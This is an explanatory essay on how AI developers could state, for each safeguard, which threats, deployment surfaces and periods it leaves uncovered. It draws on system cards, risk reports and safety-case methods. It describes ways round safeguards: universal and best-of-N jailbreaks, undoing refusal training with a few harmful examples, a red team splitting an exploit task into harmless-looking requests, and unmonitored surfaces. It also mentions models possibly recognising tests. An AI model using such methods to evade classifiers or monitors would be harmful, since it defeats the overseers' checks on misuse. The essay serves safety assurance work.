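# Stating what each AI safeguard leaves uncovered in safety cases and system cards

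## The documents and the safeguards they describe

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents explaining why they consider those models safe enough to release. Much of the explanation rests on safeguards, which are measures meant to reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, or limiting who can use it. Many developers call these "mitigations". A safeguard works against only some threats, and only where the developer has switched it on. Should developers state, for each safeguard, which threats and conditions of use it does not cover?

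A case from 2026 suggests what such a statement might contain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. A classifier is a program, often an AI model itself, that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a gap that Anthropic disclosed that August. The classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback on them from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts, and its staff read the suspicious ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. They found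 no clearly concerning misuse. No test of the classifiers on the public chat product would have revealed the gap.

### Four kinds of document

The broadest document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's standing policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards and how it makes release decisions. The company writes it in advance and applies it to all its most advanced models. Staff have to follow it, and outsiders can hold the company to it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the latest edition (2025) covers twelve companies. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, and eleven include protection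 for the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, reports the tests, risks and safeguards for a particular model. The developer publishes it with the model. Customers, researchers and officials can use it to judge whether the model suits their purpose and whether the company was right to release it, though by then the company has normally made its decision. Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments legally require large developers to publish a card whenever they put a materially more capable model into general use, or a comparable one under materially weaker safeguards. The card would have to summarise the tests and their results, the model's capabilities and limitations, and any change to earlier risk assessments. Cards often build on earlier ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), for instance,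 describes the safety measures as resting on the same foundations as those of the previous version.

A safety case, a practice borrowed from other industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a system. An independent party then reviews it, and the case and the review go to the decision-makers, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless the developer can show otherwise.

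Their account divides a safety case into four parts:

- The objectives set out what "safe enough" means. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat risk as unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people.
- The arguments are the chain of claims leading to the conclusion that the system meets the objectives.
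- The evidence supports the claims, and might include test results or the findings of outside experts.
- The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can reach the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations to a member of staff.

In a safety case, a developer has to explain why following its own framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that it followed the framework. For example, it may have to explain why a model below a certain capability threshold is safe to deploy in the chosen way.

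The last document is the risk report, a periodic assessment of the risk from all of a developer's models, given the safeguards in place. Under its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic issues one every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. It covers every publicly deployed model, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those already covered. The company's own experts draft it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and decide on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic acknowledges that the reports overlap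 a good deal with system cards. A risk report adds an overall judgement of the risk and an explanation of whether the benefits justify it.

### How the documents developed

The practice of publishing a standard document with a model goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). It was written with systems such as commercial face recognition in mind, which had failed to detect the face of the researcher Joy Buolamwini and had other errors that came to light only after people were using it. The paper proposed a one- or two-page record of a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. The record also had a section for out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Such warnings help users who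 want to avoid misapplying a model, but the safeguards on today's frontier models must also deal with users who seek out the forbidden uses.

Meta introduced public "system cards" in 2022, with an early example on how Instagram ranks its feed. According to Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, part of the reasoning was that a model card leaves out some of what matters about the product around the model. OpenAI used the name for its image generator DALL·E 2 the same year and for GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *system cards go hard*, a blog post by the software vendor Promptfoo. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration. It also lists ChatGPT's refusals and the classifiers on users' prompts as separate measures, so the card had come to describe safeguards as well as the model.

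Frontier safety frameworks began in 2023, when METR proposed the concept. Anthropic published the first that September, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. Only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

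Safety cases spread in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that checking a design against fixed rules was enough. In 2024, researchers, governments and developers were discussing their use for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues, who favour the idea, concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also cite critics who say that a weak case can give false assurance.

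Risk reports are the newest of the four. Anthropic tried the format in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which describes risk in early summer 2025, and METR was able to read the passages that the company removed from the public version. Anthropic made the reports a regular requirement in February 2026, according to its version history of the policy (2026), and published its first full Risk Report that month, with a separate analysis for each threat. Outside bodies can write risk reports too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the AI agents they use internally. GovAI's researchers hope that other companies will adopt risk reports, but point out that Anthropic's still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

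### Threat models and deployment surfaces

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, with what resources and by what route. In some threat models, the cause is an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions, with no malicious person involved.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) works through a threat model in which people with a basic scientific education want to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic expects them to need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. The safeguards would normally block those answers, so these people would need a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the safeguards. Occasional success would be of little use to them, so the jailbreak would have to be "universal", meaning that it works for most questions in the field and still gets detailed, correct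 answers. This threat model shapes the safeguards, which include a program that pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, with larger payments for more universal ones.

A deployment surface is any route by which a person or program uses a model. Surfaces include the public chat application, the API (the interface through which customers' software calls the model), internal tools, contractor platforms and test environments. Safeguards on the last three can differ from those on the public product. In its recommendations for very capable future models, Anthropic asks developers to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". Surfaces are also easy to overlook. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that its February 2026 report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

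### The main safeguards and where each one acts

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, has described the safeguards in common use. Some act very early. For example, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But much dangerous knowledge also has good uses, such as in vaccine research, and the Forum advises against relying on filtering alone. Most of the argument in the published documents depends on six other measures.

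In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on examples of declined requests, or rewards it for declining, until it declines harmful requests without outside filtering. This refusal behavior is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads published weights gets it too. The "helpful-only" versions that developers use in testing don't have it. The Forum reports that further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the refusal behavior.

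Input and output classifiers run in the software around the model. They check the user's request on its way in and the model's answer on its way out, and can stop the answer partway through. Someone has to connect them to each surface where people use the model. On a surface without them, requests and answers go unfiltered, and only the model's own refusals can prevent a harmful answer.

Account checks and bans act on the user's identity and account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. These measures do little against someone who has obtained another party's credentials, and nothing against someone running a downloaded copy of the model. Credential misuse occurred on the same contractor platforms, where a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) and used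 models outside their assigned work.

Monitoring after the fact examines stored records of use. It can be more thorough than a real-time classifier because no user is waiting for the result. In a design that Anthropic described in 2024, a cheap model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Monitoring cannot prevent the first harmful answer, but it can help a company find a persistent misuser. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026), for example, covers operations that its staff disrupted over eight months, in areas from cyberattacks to biological misuse. Monitoring misses any use on a surface that keeps no logs, or that keeps them where the monitoring system does not check.

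Vetted access applies when the developer grants permission to use a model. A company can restrict a model to organisations it has checked, or it can let checked organisations use the model with fewer filters. Anthropic does the latter for some customers with a legitimate need, after manually reviewing the organisation, its compliance with company policies and its information security. Vetting replaces the real-time classifiers for these customers, so a vetting mistake matters more than it would elsewhere. Outside vendors did the vetting on the contractor platforms, and Anthropic says many of them could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

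Weight protections apply to the computers that hold the model and the people who can reach them. Anthropic's planned controls included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, granting access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. A thief who copies the real weights can run the model without classifiers, accounts or logs. These controls don't stop a paying customer from misusing the model through the ordinary product.

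### Defence in depth and residual risk

None of the six safeguards is reliable enough alone, so developers use several together, and one can catch what another misses. This is called defence in depth. For example, an attacker might talk the model out of its refusals but still be stopped by the output classifier. If the answer gets past the classifier too, monitoring may flag the conversation afterwards, and the company can close the account.

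Layering safeguards works only if the layers are present on the same surface and do not fail for the same reason. On the contractor platforms, according to The Next Web, a single software flag meant for internal use turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging. As a result, no reviewer received the traffic, and Anthropic could find it later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

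Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are counted. Anthropic calls it "leftover risk" and commits to analysing it for each threat model in its risk reports. The estimate can be wrong if the developer is mistaken about how well a safeguard works or where it is running. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk in question very low. By August, knowing about the contractor platforms, it had revised the February rating to low.

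## What counts as an uncovered gap in a safeguard

For certain months only, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off on the contractor platforms while running on the public chat product. A useful description of a safeguard has to be able to show where and when it was running.

### Coverage as a set of combinations

One way to define a safeguard's coverage is as a set of combinations of four things:

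- the threat actor, such as a lone amateur, a criminal group, a state, or the AI system itself
- the route to harm, such as asking for help with growing a pathogen, or stealing the weights
- the deployment surface
- the period of time

A combination belongs to the coverage set C if the developer intends the safeguard to work there and it is actually running there. A combination is relevant if that actor could plausibly do serious harm by that route, on that surface, at that time. If V is the set of relevant combinations, the uncovered gaps are V \ C, the relevant combinations outside the coverage. How well the safeguard performs inside C is a separate question, to be answered by testing.

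Three kinds of actor, four routes and five surfaces already make 60 combinations at any one moment. Suppose a biology classifier is meant to stop amateurs and criminal groups but not states, and runs on four of the five surfaces. It covers 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 combinations. It doesn't cover states, routes other than biology, or the fifth surface. Those three rules describe the other 52 combinations, so there is no need to list them one by one. Many of the 52 are for other safeguards to cover.

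Developers already consider actor and surface when they think about safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) says companies choose measures based partly on what attackers can do and how people will use the model. Time is easier to forget. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had changed how one of the model's safeguards behaved and had to revise the system card to match.

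### Five things called "limitations"

Developers use the word "limitations" for several different things. The Forum's report, for example, discusses ways of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. The limits it lists include that a model may work out something dangerous from harmless material and that a user can paste the missing knowledge into the prompt. The first is a failure at the measure's intended job, but filtering the training data could never have stopped the second. In the chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the heading "Limitations" covers four ways the company could be wrong about its models, including that they may recognise tests more often than it believes.

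It helps to separate five things.

A threat is excluded by design when the developer knows about it but has decided not to use the safeguard against it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has an example. The model's classifiers block attempts to find security flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed, but they let anyone look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic's reason is that people who have the source code are more often defenders. But attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, so the exclusion lets some of them through.

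Sometimes a safeguard exists but does not run on a particular surface. Anthropic's consumer app, claude.ai, gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes some about safety. A customer who uses the API does not get those instructions by default. In Anthropic's tests with single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.53% of the time with the app's prompt and 94.67% of the time on the API with no system prompt. (Both figures leave out the classifiers that Anthropic adds in production.)

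A weakness is a failure where the safeguard is running and is supposed to work. The remaining 0.47% of responses in the app are weaknesses. The jailbreak of Fable 5 that led the US government to impose export controls was also a weakness. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

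When a condition is untested, there is no evidence of whether the safeguard works under it. The figures for harmful requests come from prompts in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but not Swahili. The model may refuse harmful requests in Swahili perfectly well, but the figures give no direct evidence either way.

Finally, there are gaps that nobody has noticed. The contractor platforms were one until 2026, as The Next Web reported.

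A boundary statement is a written account of what one safeguard covers and what it does not. A developer can include exclusions, surfaces where the safeguard is switched off, and untested conditions, because it already knows about them or could find them in its own specifications, settings and test plans. In a safety case, the same material can appear as assumptions or as defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim. Weaknesses belong with the test results because they concern performance inside the boundary. But if the developer accepts a weakness and no longer expects the safeguard to work there, the weakness has become an exclusion and should go into the statement.

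A developer can't list a gap that nobody has noticed. At most, it can make a claim that would be false if such a gap existed, for example that the classifier runs on every surface not named in the statement.

### One model sold in two versions

Anthropic sells the same weights under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), and work on building frontier AI. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and it went only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions keep this arrangement.

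What the cybersecurity classifier on this model covers depends on the version and the surface as well as on the weights. The classifier is on for someone using Fable but off for a partner using Mythos to defend critical software. In the terms used here, Mythos is a gap in the classifier's coverage that Anthropic created on purpose and relies on its vetting of partners to fill.

The September card shows how much detail a full description would need. Anthropic lifts the Mythos 5.1 safeguards by subject. Life scientists could apply to a verification programme for their field straight away, while the equivalent for cybersecurity was to follow "in the near future". Direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting, but every Claude Enterprise customer can use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. The claim that "only vetted users can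 reach Mythos" is therefore true only of direct access. On Claude Security, the protection presumably comes from the product's narrow function, which leaves the patches for a person to review.

The card is also inconsistent about which safeguards remain on Mythos. The summary describes it as having "more permissive safeguards", and a later passage as having "no safeguards". The later passage is about which version Anthropic used for testing, so "no safeguards" may be shorthand. A customer or regulator would need a list to know which classifiers still run for a given Mythos user.

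Even on Fable, a classifier that runs everywhere can have different effects in the app and on the API. When one of Fable 5's new classifiers triggers in the app, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. So the help an app user can still get depends on what Opus 4.8 can do and which requests it refuses. Anthropic reflects this in its conclusion that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

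### When the attacker is a state

Someone who steals the weights of either version gets both, without the classifiers. The safeguard against this theft is the security around the weights, which Anthropic intends to stop only some attackers.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a set of security requirements called the ASL-3 Security Standard. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. If a very skilled employee with no state behind them stole the model weights, the theft could have been called a failure of the standard under the old wording but is out of scope under the new one, even though it would be just as harmful. A company can therefore turn a weakness into an exclusion by editing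 a sentence, which is a good reason to date every boundary statement and keep the old versions.

One threat model in Anthropic's June 2026 card concerns well-resourced teams that want to develop new chemical or biological weapons and would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace such a specialist in general but could probably speed up an expert team. The company kept its existing ASL-3 security and wrote that a very capable, well-funded state that tried hard might well obtain the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights (Anthropic, 2026).

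This is close to a proper boundary statement. It names the actor, a route and the capability at stake, and the card is dated. Anthropic adds that it does not think such states are prioritizing this, or that the risk of such access is higher than for other models on the market. Both claims are about how much the gap matters, and someone could reject both and still agree about where the gap is.

### A classifier for one kind of harm

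The June card also mentions an older set of classifiers "for harmful chemical/biological use", which Anthropic has deployed with all its recent frontier models. If someone asks Fable for help breaking into a hospital's network, these classifiers should let the request pass. Under the definition, that is a gap in their coverage, which Fable's separate cybersecurity classifiers are meant to fill. It would be odd to call it a weakness, because nobody trained the older classifiers to catch such requests.

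That matters more near the edge of a subject than when the subjects are as far apart as pathogens and computer networks. The threat model in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report included radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. The phrase in the June card doesn't make clear whether the classifiers block questions about radiological and nuclear weapons, and a reader might easily assume that they do.

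A harder problem arises when an attacker splits a forbidden task into permitted pieces. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known security flaw. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers broke the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a test for a fix, without telling the model the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but in each one a second, weaker model supplied the crucial steps.

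Whether these four sessions show a weakness in the classifier or a gap in its coverage depends on what the classifier is for. If its purpose is to stop people from using Fable to build exploits, it failed. If its purpose is to block requests that violate Anthropic's policy, it made no mistake, because, as Anthropic's card points out, the policy allows each of those requests. Splitting up the task is then a route outside the classifier's coverage. Anthropic leans towards this second reading, and also expects weaker models to manage about as well unaided. If that is right, the route adds little danger and the gap hardly matters. But that expectation is a factual claim about weaker models, and it needs its own evidence, which a narrow definition of the classifier's job does not provide.

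### Monitoring when nobody stores the data

Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Without these records, monitoring can't detect attacks that show up only when many requests are compared. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each version may look unremarkable on its own.

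Starting on 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to use Mythos 5, Fable 5 or later models of similar ability. Older models stayed under their existing terms, so the gap in monitoring remained for those models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months later. By then, OpenAI had announced its own system, meant to monitor such customers without retaining what they write.

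*Covered Models*, an Anthropic help page that lists the models under special rules, now says that eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic intends this as an interim step toward a new arrangement in which customers hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by late November. A statement about the coverage of Anthropic's monitoring could therefore have been correct in July and wrong by October. The help page still says, further up and without exception, that zero retention is not available anywhere customers can use these models.

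During the temporary arrangement, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all traffic, but this closes only part of the gap. A classifier can block an obviously harmful request from a customer's employee whether or not anyone stores the text. But the purpose of storing data was to detect slow patterns across many requests, and a classifier that checks one exchange at a time is a poor substitute. Anthropic's enforcement systems also continue to apply, though the page does not explain how much they can detect across requests without stored text.

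A gap in one safeguard still counts as a gap when another safeguard covers it. The statement for the first safeguard should record the gap and name the second safeguard. Otherwise, staff who later change the second safeguard have no way of knowing that the first one relied on it.

### A boundary statement written out

The following statement is for an invented classifier at an invented company. The classifier reads requests and answers and blocks help with biological weapons.

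| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threats covered | Individuals and small groups without state backing who ask the model for help with obtaining, growing or spreading any of 40 listed pathogens. |
| Threats excluded | States. Anyone running a stolen copy of the model. Design of new pathogens. Chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber harms. |
| Surfaces where it is off | Internal research tools (about 400 staff). API accounts of 12 vetted laboratories. It runs on every other surface. |
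| Untested conditions | Languages other than the nine in our test set. Conversations longer than 200,000 tokens. Photographs of handwriting. |
| Safeguard relied on instead | Internal tools: staff review flagged logs within one day. Laboratories: vetting, renewed each year. Stolen copies: weight protections, which are not designed to stop states. New pathogens: refusal training only. Other harms: see the statements for those classifiers. |
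| Date | Correct on 1 December 2026. We will check it again by 1 March 2027, or sooner if we add a surface. |

By contrast, the statement "no safeguard is perfect" would be true whether the classifier missed one request in a million or had never been switched on. No discovery about the classifier could show the statement to be false, so readers learn nothing about this classifier from it.

The invented statement could be wrong in many ways. For example, the classifier might also be off at a thirteenth laboratory, or there might be a month in which nobody reviewed the internal logs. The riskiest sentence for the company is "It runs on every other surface", which would be false from the day of publication if everyone there had forgotten about a contractor platform. The entry on untested conditions is much safer for the company because it contains no claim about how the classifier will behave.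 It could still be wrong, for example if the test set had only six languages.

A description of a safeguard's gap is easier to check when it names or counts what is uncovered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", meaning its staff's use of advanced models that carry out tasks on their own. This usefully discloses that some internal use remains unmonitored. But if an employee discovered an internal tool without monitoring, that would be consistent with "most". A list of the unmonitored tools would let the employee check whether the company already knew about this one.

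## How a safety case records what a safeguard does not cover

A boundary statement about one classifier does not show whether the whole system is safe. The developer has to connect it to the larger safety argument, so that a gap in the classifier changes what the developer can conclude. Engineers in other industries have written such arguments for decades, and their methods include several places to record a limit. The choice affects what happens when the limit turns out to be wrong.

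### The parts of a safety argument

Many safety cases use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which lays out an argument as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports evidence from 2014 suggesting that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

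The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. The examples below use the invented biology classifier from the previous section.

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The model gives users no useful help with the 40 listed pathogens. |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a claim to smaller claims | We argue surface by surface. |
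| Solution | A pointer to a piece of evidence | Results of the November red-team test. |
| Context | Information that defines or limits the claim | "Users" means individuals and small groups without state backing. |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The classifier runs everywhere except on internal tools and at 12 vetted laboratories. |
| Justification | A reason for making the claim in this form | Our biosecurity advisers chose the 40 pathogens. |

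A safeguard's limits fit naturally in a safety case's context and assumptions. Under the standard, a claim can be true only in a stated context, and a context or assumption attached to a goal also applies to everything beneath that goal. The author therefore writes it once, near the top, but someone who goes straight to a lower box may not realise that it also limits the claim there.

It matters whether an author states a safeguard's limits in a context element or as an assumption. Suppose the company has forgotten about a contractor platform where the classifier is off. If a context element lists the surfaces the case covers, the claim is still true, because the forgotten platform was never on the list, but the platform is still unprotected. If the case instead assumes that the classifier runs everywhere except on two named surfaces, that assumption is false, and the claims that depend on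 it lose their support. The second wording is more useful to anyone outside the company.

Context elements can also be ambiguous. Graydon, a researcher then at Mälardalen University, found that the definitions of these elements allow several readings and conflict with guidance on building sound arguments. In the example, a context box containing only the words "12 vetted laboratories" might explain who the laboratories are or remove them from the claim. Two reviewers could approve the same diagram but understand its scope differently, and Graydon warns that confidence in safety might then be misplaced.

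GSN has other symbols for marking gaps. A hollow diamond under a goal shows that the author has intentionally left the argument for it undeveloped. The company could put one under "refusal training is enough to prevent help with new pathogens" if it has no argument for that yet. Since 2021, the standard has also included a notation for objections. A reviewer draws a dashed arrow from a counter-argument or contrary evidence to the part it challenges, and that part gets a cross if the challenge succeeds.

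The standard warns reviewers to aim their criticism at the right part of a safety case, because the evidence can be good even when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. For example, tests of Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers on the public chat product were accurate for that product, and the discovery of the contractor platforms did not invalidate them. The mistake was to extend those results to everyone who used the models.

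One of the standard's examples is an argument that a system is safe because its makers have dealt with every hazard. It includes the assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified". Any unnoticed gap makes this assumption false, and no amount of work on the known hazards would reveal the error.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

A developer can look for reasons to doubt such assumptions. Safety engineers call these reasons defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws on a distinction between two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a transcript in which the model explains how to grow a listed pathogen. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason for believing the claim. For example, if the test set left out Swahili, the results are no reason to trust the classifier in that language. Weaknesses are usually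 rebutting defeaters, and untested conditions are usually undercutting ones.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method devised by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes a systematic search for defeaters (doubts about the argument) part of building the case. Their later paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), summarizes the rules. Every line of argument must end in evidence, an assumption or a residual risk. The team must either refute each defeater, which can then stay in the file as commentary, or accept it as a residual risk. The team then assesses the residual risks and must eliminate all but the negligible ones.

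This is stricter than listing the gaps. For the invented classifier, the company might refute the doubt about the 12 laboratories by showing that its vetting works. It could not refute the doubt about a state stealing the weights this way, because its weight protections are not designed to stop states. It would have to argue that the remaining risk is negligible, strengthen the protections, or narrow the main claim to exclude states. Narrowing the claim would avoid the doubt without resolving it, but the change would be visible in the claim itself. European Union rules apply a related idea by requiring developers to list conditions that would invalidate their justification.

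Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on part of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but all of them had to be true, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). They doubt that anyone could reach such levels where the components involve judgements about the future. The figures assume that the components are independent, and an argument with separate lines of support for the same claim might give higher confidence. Still, every extra assumption lowers confidence somewhat, including unwritten ones.

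Barrett and colleagues also recommend explicitly assigning people from outside the company to find flaws in the safety case, as outside reviewers have begun to do with real risk reports. The people who built a system tend to miss the same problems when reviewing it that they missed when building it.

### Two fields that require a statement of scope

Aviation suggests why the conditions deserve so much attention. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that left out some hazardous circumstance, which is a gap rather than a weakness in the terms used here. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

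Two other fields make developers write down the conditions in advance. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. To get a certificate, a company has to write a security target, a document that lists the threats the product is meant to counter and the assumptions about its surroundings, such as a locked server room or trustworthy administrators. The company must link each threat to something in the product or its surroundings that deals with it. The evaluators test the product against these claims but take the assumptions as given, and the buyer is responsible for making them true.

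An accurate certificate can still give a particular buyer very little information. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The certificate therefore did not cover use by a company that exposed the system to determined attackers on the internet. Anyone could find this out from the public documents, but not from the certificate alone.

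For automated vehicles, the equivalent is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, which may include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. SAE International, an engineering body, defines the term in its widely used standard on levels of driving automation. California has required companies applying to deploy driverless cars to declare this domain, to name common conditions such as fog or snow that the cars cannot handle, and to certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain.

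The last requirement goes beyond disclosure. Bloomfield and Rushby group operational design domains with the pressure and temperature limits in a nuclear plant, where a separate protection system can keep the plant within those limits. A Common Criteria product keeps working when someone leaves the server room unlocked, and Anthropic's models kept working on a platform without classifiers. A developer could come closer to the vehicle rule by making its servers reject any request that has not passed through the classifier, unless it comes from a platform on a list of approved exceptions. Someone who set up a new contractor platform and forgot the classifier would then discover the mistake as soon as the servers rejected its requests.

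### The Nimrod safety case

A full list of claims, assumptions and hazards does not protect anyone if the people filling it in already believe the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case. According to an extract from *The Nimrod Review* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

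In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry he led, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork and box-ticking.

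Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the design flaws that contributed to the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989, and that earlier incidents should have served as warnings. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

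Judging all safety cases by this one would be a mistake. In his review of a paper critical of safety cases by the engineer Nancy Leveson, Wilkinson complains that she gives Nimrod far more space than the researchers who report benefits. He also explains that evidence on safety cases is thin because major accidents are rare and the ones a safety case prevented are hard to count.

Nimrod shows what could go wrong with boundary statements. Staff who already believe a model is safe could complete the form in an afternoon by copying last year's exclusions, and it would look the same as one written after checking every surface.

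### A worked case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete public example of a safety case for AI safeguards. The team came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and three other bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one way to make such a case, which developers would need to adapt to their own threat models.

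Without safeguards, the hypothetical developer's assistant could meaningfully help someone trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards make up for this ability, since it cannot argue that the model lacks it. The safeguards include refusal training, identity checks, input and output classifiers, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and updates every 24 hours to block discovered jailbreaks.

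The top claim, C0, is that with these safeguards the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

- C1 is that only one route to harm matters. The assistant could push the risk over the threshold only by helping novices along this route. The evidence is experts' reading of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.
- C2 is that the risk along this route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures.
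- C3 is that the safeguards will in fact stay in place and keep working.

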